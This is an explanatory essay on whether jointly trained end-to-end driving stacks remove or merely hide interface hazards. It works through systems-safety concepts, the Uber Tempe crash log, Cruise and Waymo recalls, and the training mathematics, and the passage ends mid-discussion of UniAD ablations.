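# Whether end-to-end learning removes or hides interface hazards in automated driving

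## How driving stacks are built and how their hazards are analysed

An automated driving system steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle using data from its cameras and other sensors. The driving stack is all the software between the raw sensor data and the commands that control the vehicle. For more than two decades, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), engineers built the stack from modules, each with an assigned function such as detecting objects or choosing a path, and specified by hand how the modules connected. By 2024 and 2025, much of the industry was moving to an end-to-end approach, in which neural networks learn the whole driving task from recorded driving. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces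 the end-to-end approach to ALVINN, a small network that in 1988 produced steering commands from a camera and a laser range finder.

The change matters for safety because some crashes of the older systems came at least partly from the rules for exchanging information between working modules. One was the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

### One pedestrian through a modular stack

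Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second, about 43 kilometres an hour. A woman 40 metres ahead is three metres from the edge of the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. She will enter the lane in two seconds. If the car keeps its speed, it will reach her crossing point a little over a second later.

The cameras produce images, and the lidar, a laser scanner, produces a cloud of measured points. The perception module finds the woman in this data and passes on a box around her, the label "pedestrian", a position and perhaps a speed, but not the image. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), a narrative review, notes that a detector typically outputs only the box and the label and so drops context that later modules could use. If the woman is looking at her phone, the planner does not receive that information.

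Each box describes the pedestrian at one instant. Tracking, which some stacks count as part of perception, links the boxes over time. It matches the box in the current image to the one from a tenth of a second earlier and outputs a track, which is an identity with a history of positions from which her speed and heading can be calculated. Developers have to write rules for how long the track lasts when she walks behind a van and what happens to its history if her label changes.

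Prediction uses the track to forecast where she will be over the next several seconds. Its message might be a list of future positions with times, or a few alternatives with probabilities, such as 70 per cent that she crosses and 30 per cent that she stops at the kerb. The label can matter here too, since a designer may well give pedestrians and parked cars different kinds of forecast. Planning combines the forecasts with the map and the route to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point. Here it should slow the car and let her pass, but whether it does may depend on another rule that sets how probable her crossing must be before the car gives way. Control then converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

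An interface is what one part passes to another, together with the rules for when and how the parts pass and use it. A modular stack is one whose modules are developed or trained separately and connected by hand-defined interfaces. Its great practical advantage is that engineers can read the messages between modules. If the car fails to slow, they can tell from the log whether the box was missing, the track broken or the forecast wrong, and replace the faulty module without changing the others. However, Chen and colleagues note that errors can compound from module to module and that information is lost along the way. Modular stacks are still in use. The rule-based stack remains the default in version 2.0.0 of the open-source project Autoware, according to Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*.

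### Training the whole stack at once

A modular stack can contain plenty of machine learning, and many of Autoware's perception modules are neural networks. It differs from an end-to-end system in what each network is trained to do. Developers usually train and score a detector on detection alone, with a measure such as mean average precision, which rewards finding objects and placing their bounding boxes accurately. They judge a planner on safety and comfort. Chen and colleagues observe that these objectives need not align. A standard detection score penalises missing a pedestrian behind a distant fence about as much as missing one at the kerb, though only the pedestrian at the kerb should change how the car drives.

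End-to-end training, or joint training, uses the error in the final driving output to adjust every learned part of the system. In its simplest form, the model receives a stretch of recorded sensor data and proposes a trajectory. The training program calculates the error by comparing this trajectory with what the human driver in the recording did. It then works backwards through the model, a procedure called backpropagation, to calculate whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller. It shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then moves on to the next recording. If the proposed trajectory braked late for the woman because the early layers of the network had passed on too little information about her, training adjusts those layers without an engineer having to decide what they should have passed on. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe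 a second phase that commonly follows, in which the model is rewarded for safe and smooth driving, often in simulation, so that it can become better than the drivers it copied.

Chen and colleagues define an end-to-end system as "fully differentiable", roughly meaning that small changes in any weight produce gradual changes in the output. The backward calculation depends on this. With a hand-written rule such as "ignore any object seen in fewer than three images", the output stays the same and then jumps. The error signal cannot pass back through such a rule in the ordinary way, so joint training tends to remove such rules from the path between sensors and trajectory.

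A learned representation takes their place. This is the list of numbers a network uses internally to describe a scene, in a format that comes from training. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of MoST, a 2024 Waymo research system that computes a list of numbers for each object. For a pedestrian, some of those numbers might reflect the position of the head, arms and legs, although no programmer defined a field for them.

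Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI, says that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy rather than an architecture. Engineers can keep modules and still train them together, so the term covers designs both with and without modules.

A monolithic model has no designed internal modules. Autoware describes one as having no traffic-light detection or lane detection, with any such information it uses only implicit in its internal numbers. A modular end-to-end model keeps named modules, links them by learned representations and trains them jointly. Autoware's roadmap includes one such design, in which the output of learned perception still has to meet the requirements of learned planning. The project expects this design to make testing and debugging easier.

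The border between the two is not sharp. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told Yoshida in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that assigning perception to one "attention head" (a parallel processing unit inside a large network) and planning to another already counts as a form of modular end-to-end. Mathias Pillin, chief technology officer of Bosch Mobility, showed a design with blocks for perception, fusion and planning, and said that training adapts the interfaces between them. Yoshida reports that an audience member asked how readable those interfaces are and got no clear answer. After joint training, a module's name is a much weaker guide to what the module passes on than to what its designers meant it to do.

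As for who uses what in late 2026, the public evidence consists mostly of the developers' own descriptions.

- Tesla is the best-known case on the monolithic side. The page for *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a June keynote by its AI chief Ashok Elluswamy, describes the company's driving software as an end-to-end network that uses only cameras.
- Wayve, a British developer, also presents a single model for the whole task, though Understanding AI spotted a separate "safety expert" subsystem in its diagram.
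- The Japanese company Turing uses one model from camera images to path and control, according to a report on a September industry summit, Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).
- Waymo trains a few large components jointly but, in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), rejects a pure end-to-end design and adds a separate onboard check.
- Nvidia runs a classical stack beside a learned one and lets an arbitration layer choose between their trajectories, as Nikkei Business also reports.

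At the same summit, Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting said that hybrids of hand-written rules and end-to-end models are the mainstream of development. If he is right, fully monolithic stacks are less common than their publicity suggests.

### Hazards, failures and control

Safety engineers use "hazard" more narrowly than most people do. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as any harm to something that stakeholders value, such as a death, an injury or a wrecked car. A hazard is a system state, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. In the example, the loss would be the woman's injury or death, and the hazard would be that the car does not keep a safe distance from her. The hazard can occur without the loss, because she may jump back in time. The definition also directs attention to what the designers can influence. They have some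 control over how close the car comes and how fast, but they cannot stop her from stepping into the road.

A component fails when it stops doing what its specification requires, as when the lidar goes dead or a brake line leaks. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to list "brake failure" among the hazards, since it is a possible cause of one. The distinction between failures and hazards matters because a hazard can exist when no component has failed.

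The older methods of hazard analysis have trouble with such cases. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through the components one by one and list how each can fail and what would follow. A fault tree starts with the accident and branches down through "and" and "or" gates to events such as the failure of a single part. The analyst assigns each event a probability and combines them. If the main brake circuit and its backup each fail on one trip in 10,000, and they fail independently, both fail on one trip in 100 million.

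Both methods work with failed parts because engineers developed this style of analysis for electromechanical equipment, where parts wear out at measurable rates and connections are few and known. Leveson (2004, *Safety Science*) grants that models of accidents as chains of events work well for losses caused by physical failures. However, the arithmetic assumes that components behave the same alone as they do in the whole, that they are largely independent, and that feedback loops do not matter. This style of analysis suits software poorly. Software does not wear out, and given the same inputs and internal state it normally does the same thing every time, so a random failure rate describes very little about it.

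Leveson and Thomas illustrate the gap with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to switch off its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. The sensors in its legs that detected touchdown also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved as expected and the software had met its requirements, so even a careful failure-mode table for either part would have had no obvious row for this. An interface hazard is a dangerous system state of this kind, which arises from how parts exchange or use information while each part works as designed.

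Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, based her approach to safety on systems theory, which developed after the Second World War through work on missile and early-warning systems. In this view, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how parts interact and cannot be determined by examining any part alone. For example, the same detector, which takes half a second to recognise pedestrians, may be safe with a planner that slows down for unidentified objects but deadly with one that ignores them.

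Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, because if safety depends on interactions, keeping a system safe means constraining them. A controller issues commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses commands using a process model, which is its internal representation of the process's state. The Mars lander's process model wrongly represented the craft as being on the ground when it was still in the air. Broken parts are still one cause of control failure in this theory, along with missing feedback, bad requirements and conflicting commands.

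The hazard analysis that follows from this theory is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It has four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses to prevent, the boundary of the system and the hazards.
2. Model the control structure, a diagram of which controllers command what and which feedback they receive. It shows functions and not wiring, and it can include people as well as software.
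3. Identify unsafe control actions. A command can lead to a hazard because it is missing, because the controller gives it in the wrong context, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a safe one would not take effect.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software but no failure. They advocate the method, and their handbook does not cite the individual studies, so their claim is a good reason to try STPA on a driving stack but does not prove that it will succeed there.

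Developers of jointly trained models argue that training the whole stack on driving removes hand-defined interfaces. The removal claim is that this also removes interface hazards. Critics reply that the same unsafe interactions persist inside the network, where analysts can no longer identify them because finding where something went wrong becomes "just short of impossible", as Mauricio Muñoz of the research centre AI Sweden told Yoshida.

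## What an interface hazard is, shown on the 2018 Tempe crash

The removal claim and the reply to it depend on what counts as an interface hazard. The Tempe crash is a good case for settling this because investigators published the software's moment-by-moment output and the rules that produced it.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The main public account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The board identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's own emergency braking. These findings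 do not explain why the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but made no plan to slow down for her until 0.2 seconds before impact.

### From detection to impact

The car was travelling north at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand through lane. The woman was walking from the median on the car's left, across the left through lane and into the car's path.

Uber's perception software put each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. To forecast where an object would go, the stack combined its track with a goal, an assumption about where objects of that class usually head. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the rules:

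- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally got the goal of following that lane.
- An "other" object got no goal. The system treated it as stationary and did not count it as an obstacle unless it was already directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either, though the system could extrapolate from her observed velocity as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.
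- When an object's class changed, the system stopped using its past positions. This is the track reset.

Two further rules limited braking in emergencies. When the system detected a hazard that it could not avoid within its normal braking limits, action suppression delayed braking for one second. If the danger remained, the system would then brake up to those limits only if that could still prevent the collision. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

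The log shows these rules at work on the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Rule or event behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection; radar estimates a speed |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | New object without history; no goal for "other" |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Track reset |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | Lane-following goal |
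| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | Track reset at each change; lane-following goal whenever "vehicle" persists |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Track reset |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Lane-following goal |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Track reset; no goal for "other" |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Track reset, then a goal; action suppression begins |
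| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Suppression ends; gradual slowing and an audible alert, but no hard braking |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which happened at 39 mph. The car had slowed by a few miles an hour by then, mostly for a right turn already on its route.

The system began losing information early. The radar estimated the woman's speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the system treated her as a new object whose velocity it could not determine. Starting 3.8 seconds before impact, the system switched her label between "vehicle" and "other" for more than a second, and each change erased her tracking history.

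The track reset explains only part of the failed prediction. In the log, the label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, so the system had about a second of unbroken history. The pedestrian was walking sideways across the lane during that second, but the system kept predicting that she would travel along it. The goal for bicycles seems to have counted for more than her recent movement. A longer history might or might not have changed the prediction. The two rules together kept her crossing out of the forecast, because the reset kept the evidence of sideways movement short and the goal pointed the forecast in another direction.

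At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around her on the right. This would have been sensible for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right, so the plan took the car towards where she was heading. The plan stayed valid for two more data points and then failed. The system still had not detected that she was crossing. She was now within the car's lane, and the system again labelled her a bicycle and assigned that bicycle a goal, which put the predicted path in the car's lane instead of the left lane.

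The system never applied its rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks, because it never classified her as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk. In its later analysis, the agency explains more carefully that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing mid-block. If the system had classified her correctly, its forecast would have depended on her observed velocity, and on the classification staying the same for long enough to measure it.

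The published rules do not explain every line of the log. At 4.2 and 2.6 seconds a new label produced a stationary forecast, but at 1.2 seconds a new label came with a goal immediately. The NTSB notes that path prediction also depended on many factors it does not list. So even in a modular stack, with readable messages and a cooperative developer, outsiders got only an approximate account of how one module used another's output.

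The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A fault monitor detects dead sensors and crashed processes but cannot detect a wrong label, so the lack of reported failures doesn't show that the labels were correct.

### The last moment to brake

Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity. It also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). These limits determine the latest moment the system could have started braking and still stopped the car before it reached the woman.

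Take a speed of 44.7 mph, which is 20.0 metres per second, and assume that the brakes follow the command without delay.

1. Deceleration has to build up from zero to 7 m/s² at 5 m/s³, which takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds.
2. During the build-up the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 metres per second, so 15.1 remain.
3. It covers 20.0 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6 = 25.7 metres in that time.
4. From 15.1 metres per second, constant braking at 7 m/s² takes another 15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.3 metres.

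The total is 42 metres. At 20 metres per second a car covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before the impact. The real deadline was slightly earlier, because the car was already slowing for its turn and took a little longer over the last stretch. The NTSB places it 243 feet, or 74 metres, from the impact point at 3.9 seconds. From there it would have reached the 42-metre mark about 2.3 seconds before impact. (The NTSB also mentions 2.1 seconds, but as the time the car would need to come to rest from 44 mph under the hardest braking it was capable of.)

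The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, roughly a second too late. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 22 metres from the pedestrian, around half the distance it needed to stop. At the last moment when braking could have stopped the car in time, the system classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The lidar had by then been measuring her position for about three seconds.

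A complete stop was not strictly necessary, since a slower car would also have given her more time to get out of its way. But the emergency rules made late braking very unlikely. The system defined an emergency as a situation it could not avoid within its limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³. After waiting a second, it checked whether the same limits would now be enough. If the obstacle was still in the way, they could not be, because the car was some 20 metres closer. The rule permitting braking up to the limit could therefore apply only if the situation had eased in the meantime, for instance because the obstacle had moved.

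This probably made the impact in Tempe much faster. Tempe police determined that the SUV could decelerate at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road. If the brakes had reached full force instantly, the car could have stopped from 43 mph in about 21 metres, slightly less than the distance available 1.2 seconds before impact. Assuming a brake delay of 0.3 seconds, it would have hit her at roughly 20 mph instead of 39. Uber's own braking limits, especially the jerk limit, which made braking build up slowly, would have allowed much less slowing. Under those limits, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph even if braking had begun at once.

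Each of these rules had a reason. Uber told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because the developmental system might detect hazards that did not exist and perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. Hard braking in response to a false detection can itself cause a crash. The one-second delay also gave the operator time to take over, although the system did not alert her when the delay began.

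### What the definition covers

In Tempe, the interface hazard was a car closing at 20 metres per second on a person it did not predict would cross, although its sensors had supplied positions that showed the person crossing. The hazard arose from the rules for how the prediction system handled an object's track when the perception system changed the object's label, and from how the new label determined the object's predicted goal.

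In his MIT thesis, John Thomas calls accidents caused by such hazards "component interaction accidents". *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) counts such interactions among the causes of loss that are growing in number and importance. The idea is well established in systems safety, but the condition that each part "works as designed" needs care when one part is a classifier.

"As designed" has to mean that a part performs as well as its designers expected and accepted, mistakes included. Uber's perception system classified the woman as a vehicle and later as a bicycle, but no designer expects a classifier to be right every time. Uber evidently didn't, since it built action suppression to deal with false alarms. On that reading, the changing labels were ordinary behaviour for an immature classifier, and the danger came from rules that worked only if labels were stable. If Uber's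 perception team had promised stable labels, the classifier would have broken its specification and the case would look more like a component failure, but there is no public evidence of such a promise. Perhaps interface hazards often exist exactly because nobody wrote down what one part could rely on from another.

The practical test for an interface hazard is therefore whether the dangerous state would disappear if each part's output stayed as it was, errors included, and only the rules for passing it on and using it changed. In the Tempe crash, keeping the woman's past positions each time her label changed, and letting them outweigh the goal, would very likely have revealed that she was crossing. Uber later changed its software along these lines.

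Several misclassifications occurred in this crash, but a misclassification is a wrong output from one part of the system rather than an interface hazard, and it can be harmless. A pedestrian whom the system consistently mislabels as a bicycle is in little danger if the forecast follows her actual movement. The track reset can do damage even when every label is right. If a cyclist rides off the kerb, dismounts halfway across and pushes the bicycle the rest of the way, a perfect classifier would change the label from bicycle to pedestrian, and the reset would delete the cyclist's tracking history in the middle of the road.

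Missing requirements are harder to separate from interface hazards. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* distinguishes software that correctly implements an unsafe specification from software whose requirements omit some behaviour needed for safety. The track reset is an unsafe specification, because the software followed its rules. The lack of a mid-block crossing goal is an omission within the prediction module. Engineers could have found it by giving that module a perfect, steady pedestrian track and checking which goals it considered. The same test would have missed the reset, which happens only when the label changes.

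Interface hazards and missing requirements overlap, though. The Mars Polar Lander was a clear case of an interface hazard, and its software lacked a requirement about how to use another part's signal. A missing requirement can cause an interface hazard, which is the dangerous state itself.

A sensor fault is the easiest failure to tell apart from an interface hazard. On a sensor error, Uber's system could disengage and sound an alert to the operator. It had no such procedure for an object whose label had changed several times in two seconds, although that pattern was visible in its own data and was a fair sign that its representation of the road was wrong.

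### An articulated bus and a towed truck

The definition fits the Tempe crash well because it was based on that crash. Two later recalls are a harder test. In the United States, a developer that finds a safety defect files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, even if the remedy is only a software update.

On 23 March 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible connection. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) lists three conditions for the error: the system first detected both sections, the rear section then completely blocked the front one from view, and the bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds of that.

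Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the system had seen the front section of the bus and recognised that the bus could bend, so it predicted that the rear would follow the front. Once the front was out of sight, the system relied on a prediction that it would keep moving forwards. The car therefore reacted as if the rear were moving forwards too, although the rear was braking in plain view.

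It is reasonable for a driving system to remember objects that pass out of sight, and to expect the back half of a bus to follow the front half. The danger arose because the stack let a forecast about the part of the bus it could not see override its observation of the part it could. This was a problem with how the stack used information, and it passes the practical test because giving priority to the rear section's observed movement would have removed the danger without better sensing. The Tempe stack discarded an object's history too readily, while this one kept it too long, so no simple rule such as "always keep the history" would have been safe in both cases.

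An interface hazard is the more natural reading of Cruise's description of the bus case, but the description does not prove it. The definition refers to parts, and Cruise does not disclose whether the remembered front section and the observed rear section came from different modules or met inside a single prediction program. If they met inside one program, the conflict was internal to a module, and whether to call it an interface hazard depends on how finely one divides the stack. It is also unclear whether the software worked as designed. Cruise calls the problem an "error" and traces it to a software release of 12 January 2023, which fits either an unwise rule or a programming mistake.

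The Waymo case is even less clear. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backwards-facing pickup along the centre turn lane, with the pickup angled into the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind and touched the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car touched the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) says the cars incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, adds that the pickup's rearmost axle was steered at a significant angle, which kept the pickup from following straight behind the tow truck.

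The second contact shows that this was not a random fault in one vehicle, because two cars with the same software met the same odd arrangement and made the same mistake. At least two explanations remain. Perception may have passed on the pickup's position and heading correctly, and a rule in prediction may have given more weight to the heading, or to the assumption that towed vehicles follow their tow truck, than to the observed movement. That would be an interface hazard much like the one with the bus. Or a learned prediction module may not have been trained on a pickup towed in this way and produced a poor forecast from good input, which would be an error of one component. Both explanations fit everything that Waymo has published.

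The definition therefore gives a clear answer for Tempe, a probable one for the bus and none for the towed truck. The answers differ mostly because the companies disclosed different amounts. Identifying an interface hazard requires knowing what passed between the parts, and the recall process does not reliably reveal that. Both companies listed the cause of the defect as "not reported", although Cruise described much of the mechanism elsewhere on the form. Recent filings are no more precise. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes cars driving at speed into freeway construction zones to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. Wrong priorities could be an interaction between working parts, but failing to recognise the zone is a perception error.

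### Whether anyone had named these hazards

The critics' reply has more force if analysts actually name the interface hazards of modular stacks.

Uber knew that people cross roads in the middle of a block. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists jaywalkers among the scenarios in vehicle operators' training, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during test drives. The fleet had driven the crash route about 50,000 times. Yet the prediction software had no goal to assign to someone crossing mid-block. Uber had a technical System Safety team but no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment procedures among the factors contributing to the crash.

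All this shows that Uber knew about jaywalkers, but not that anyone at the company had recognised the less obvious problem of what a change of label would do to a jaywalker's track. Peter Ladkin, a system-safety specialist in Bielefeld, thought that any decent hazard identification process would have flagged the reset. His message to a mailing list of safety engineers appears in a reply by Driscoll (2019), *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*. However, Ladkin was writing after the crash, from a news article about it, and hazards are much easier to spot after an accident.

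Here he was probably still right. Four classes allow only 12 possible changes from one class to another. An analyst could have gone through them and asked what information prediction had about the object's past immediately after each change. Each time, the answer would have been none. The analyst could then have asked what happens if the label changes again before a new history has built up. This analysis requires a list of the messages and the rules for using them, but no special insight into neural networks. Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, questioned the need for the classes. He would divide objects into those the car must not hit and those it may hit, such as plastic bags. His scheme would have left far fewer label changes to trigger a reset, but it would also have lost what the labels contribute to a forecast.

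The bus collision would have been harder to anticipate. Cruise's cars met articulated buses every day and had driven more than a million driverless miles without a similar collision. Extensive simulation showed that a repeat was extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions, so more testing would have been a poor way to find the hazard. An analyst who knew the rule could have asked what the car does when the visible half of a bus contradicts the forecast for the hidden half. But the faulty software had been released only ten weeks before the crash, so the analyst would have had to ask after that update, and again after every later one.

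Ladkin similarly argued that running two automatic braking systems side by side would require someone to analyse all their interactions, which he called "a monster task". Any modular stack with enough rules presents the same difficulty, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of rules, even though each rule may be readable by itself. Hand-defined interfaces gave Uber's engineers what they needed to identify the hazard in Tempe, but the rule stayed in the software until after the crash. A fair comparison with jointly trained models should therefore count the hazards that analysts of modular stacks find in practice, not all those they could have found.

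## The argument that joint training removes interface hazards

Developers mostly defend joint training by arguing that it produces better driving, and their claims about interfaces are part of that argument. Ashok Elluswamy explained Tesla's choice in an October 2025 talk, published as *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). His first reason was that engineers cannot write code that captures how people want a car to drive, such as how early it should brake for an obstacle. He then called the interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and said that it can lose critical information and that carrying uncertainty across it is hard. In a later post on X, which *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reproduces, he called the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined".

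In August 2026, Waymo gave a related reason for replacing many specialised modules with a few large models. Waymo said the change lets data determine what is relevant, instead of "brittle human priors" (assumptions engineers build in beforehand).

Neither company spells out the removal claim as a safety argument. Put together, though, their remarks support one with four premises:

1. Hand-defined messages discard information that the planner needs.
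2. Joint training lets the driving error reshape what one part passes to the next.
3. The learned message therefore keeps what matters for driving.
4. Once no hand-written rule remains, no such rule can misfire.

The premise that the learned message keeps what matters carries most of the weight, and it has the weakest evidence.

### What a message can lose

A theorem supports the point about lost information. Call the sensor data X, the message that perception computes from it M, and the fact that the planner needs Y, for instance whether a pedestrian is about to cross. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The data-processing inequality is then

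I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

Processing sensor data can lose information about whether a pedestrian will cross, but cannot add any. Suppose that half the pedestrians waiting at a kerb are about to step out, and that their posture reveals which ones. The camera image then carries one bit of information about whether each pedestrian will cross. If perception sends the planner only a label and a box that are the same for both groups, that message carries zero bits, and even a perfect planner could only guess who will step out.

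However, the inequality holds for every message computed from X, including learned representations. It gives engineers a reason to ask what a message leaves out, but it doesn't imply that a network will leave out the right things. Hand-defined messages don't have to be narrow either. Engineers can add a field for posture, or pass on probabilities instead of a single label. In his June 2026 keynote, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy granted that developers can technically attach probability distributions to each part's errors, but he doubted that this works well in practice. The better argument for the premise is that engineers have to think of every field in a hand-defined message in advance.

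The theorem also assumes a planner that makes the best possible use of the message. A real planner learns from a limited number of recordings and may drive better when it receives less information.

### How driving error changes the message

Let x be the sensor data, z the message and τ the planned trajectory. Perception computes z = g(x; θ), where θ stands for its weights, and the planner computes τ = h(z; φ) with weights φ. In a modular stack, developers choose θ to minimise a perception loss, such as the error in box positions. They then choose φ to minimise a driving loss while θ stays fixed. Joint training chooses both to minimise the driving loss. The chain rule gives the direction in which to change perception:

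∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂τ × ∂τ/∂z × ∂z/∂θ

The middle factor is how much the trajectory changes when the message changes, so training adjusts the perception weights most where a different message would change the driving.

A toy case with one weight on each side of the interface shows the effect. The sensors supply evidence of sideways movement, x = 1. Perception multiplies it by θ = 0.2, so the message to the planner is 0.2. The planner multiplies that by φ = 2 and brakes at 0.4. The human driver braked at 1 on the same scale.

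1. The squared error is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and its slope with respect to braking is 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2.
2. Multiplying by φ and x gives the slope with respect to θ, which is −2.4.
3. A training step of size 0.1 raises θ from 0.2 to 0.44. The same step moves φ only from 2 to 2.024.
4. On the next pass the message is 0.44 and the car brakes at 0.89.

Most of the correction went into the message. If perception's output is replaced with a hard rule that passes on 1 when θx exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the message is 0 and stays 0 when θ increases slightly. The slope is therefore zero, so training has no gradient for adjusting θ, and the planner never receives information about the pedestrian's movement.

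Real systems apply this only in part. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, introduced UniAD, a modular end-to-end model that became a standard reference point for later research. It links learned modules for tracking, mapping, forecasting the movement of other road users, forecasting which patches of ground will be occupied, and planning. Its main training stage minimises a sum:

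L = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occupancy + L_planning

The driving error is only one of five terms in the training loss, so a weight can change to improve tracking even if driving does not improve. To save memory, Hu and colleagues also froze the network that extracts features from the camera images and the encoder that converts those features into a view from above. The driving error could therefore change what the later modules passed to one another, but not the camera information they received. Elluswamy makes a stronger claim for Tesla's model, saying that gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

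### A flickering label and a continuous message

Since gradients need smooth functions, joint training favours messages made of continuous numbers. This helps when an object's classification keeps changing, as it did in Tempe. Suppose a stack has tracked a woman walking across the road at 1.5 metres per second for a while, and its score for "vehicle" wavers around 0.5. If the stack uses a hard label and resets the track when the label changes, as Uber's did, it deletes her past positions every time the score crosses 0.5.

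A different stack might pass the score itself downstream and forecast her sideways speed as a weighted average of zero and her observed 1.5. The score is the weight on zero, the sideways speed expected of a vehicle because vehicles keep to their lanes, and one minus the score is the weight on 1.5. The last column of the table uses the same average, but first puts the score through a steep S-shaped curve, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−100 × (score − 0.5))).

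| Time (s) | Score for "vehicle" | Hard label | Positions left after track reset | Blended forecast (m/s) | Steep blend (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.52 | Vehicle | 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | Other | 1 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | Vehicle | 1 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | Other | 1 | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | Vehicle | 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

With the reset, the stack never holds two positions at once, so it cannot calculate a speed. The plain blend gives a steady speed, but only about half the woman's real one. Continuity has removed the jumps but left this error, which joint training could then reduce if the recordings contain enough people who look like her to the network.

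The steep blend flickers almost as badly as the label. Its curve is mathematically smooth, so backpropagation can produce something like it, and the code would contain no threshold.

### Whether the learned message keeps what matters

UniAD's 2023 ablations, in which Hu and colleagues removed modules and retrained the model, are the usual evidence that joint training improves what passes between modules. They used nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives, for an open-loop test, which only compares a model's output with a recording. A version trained only on planning produced colliding plans 0.77 per cent of the time. A version trained on all five tasks together, but as separate branches on shared features, did worse, at 0.94 per cent. The full model, which links its modules through learned representations, had a rate of 0.43 per cent.

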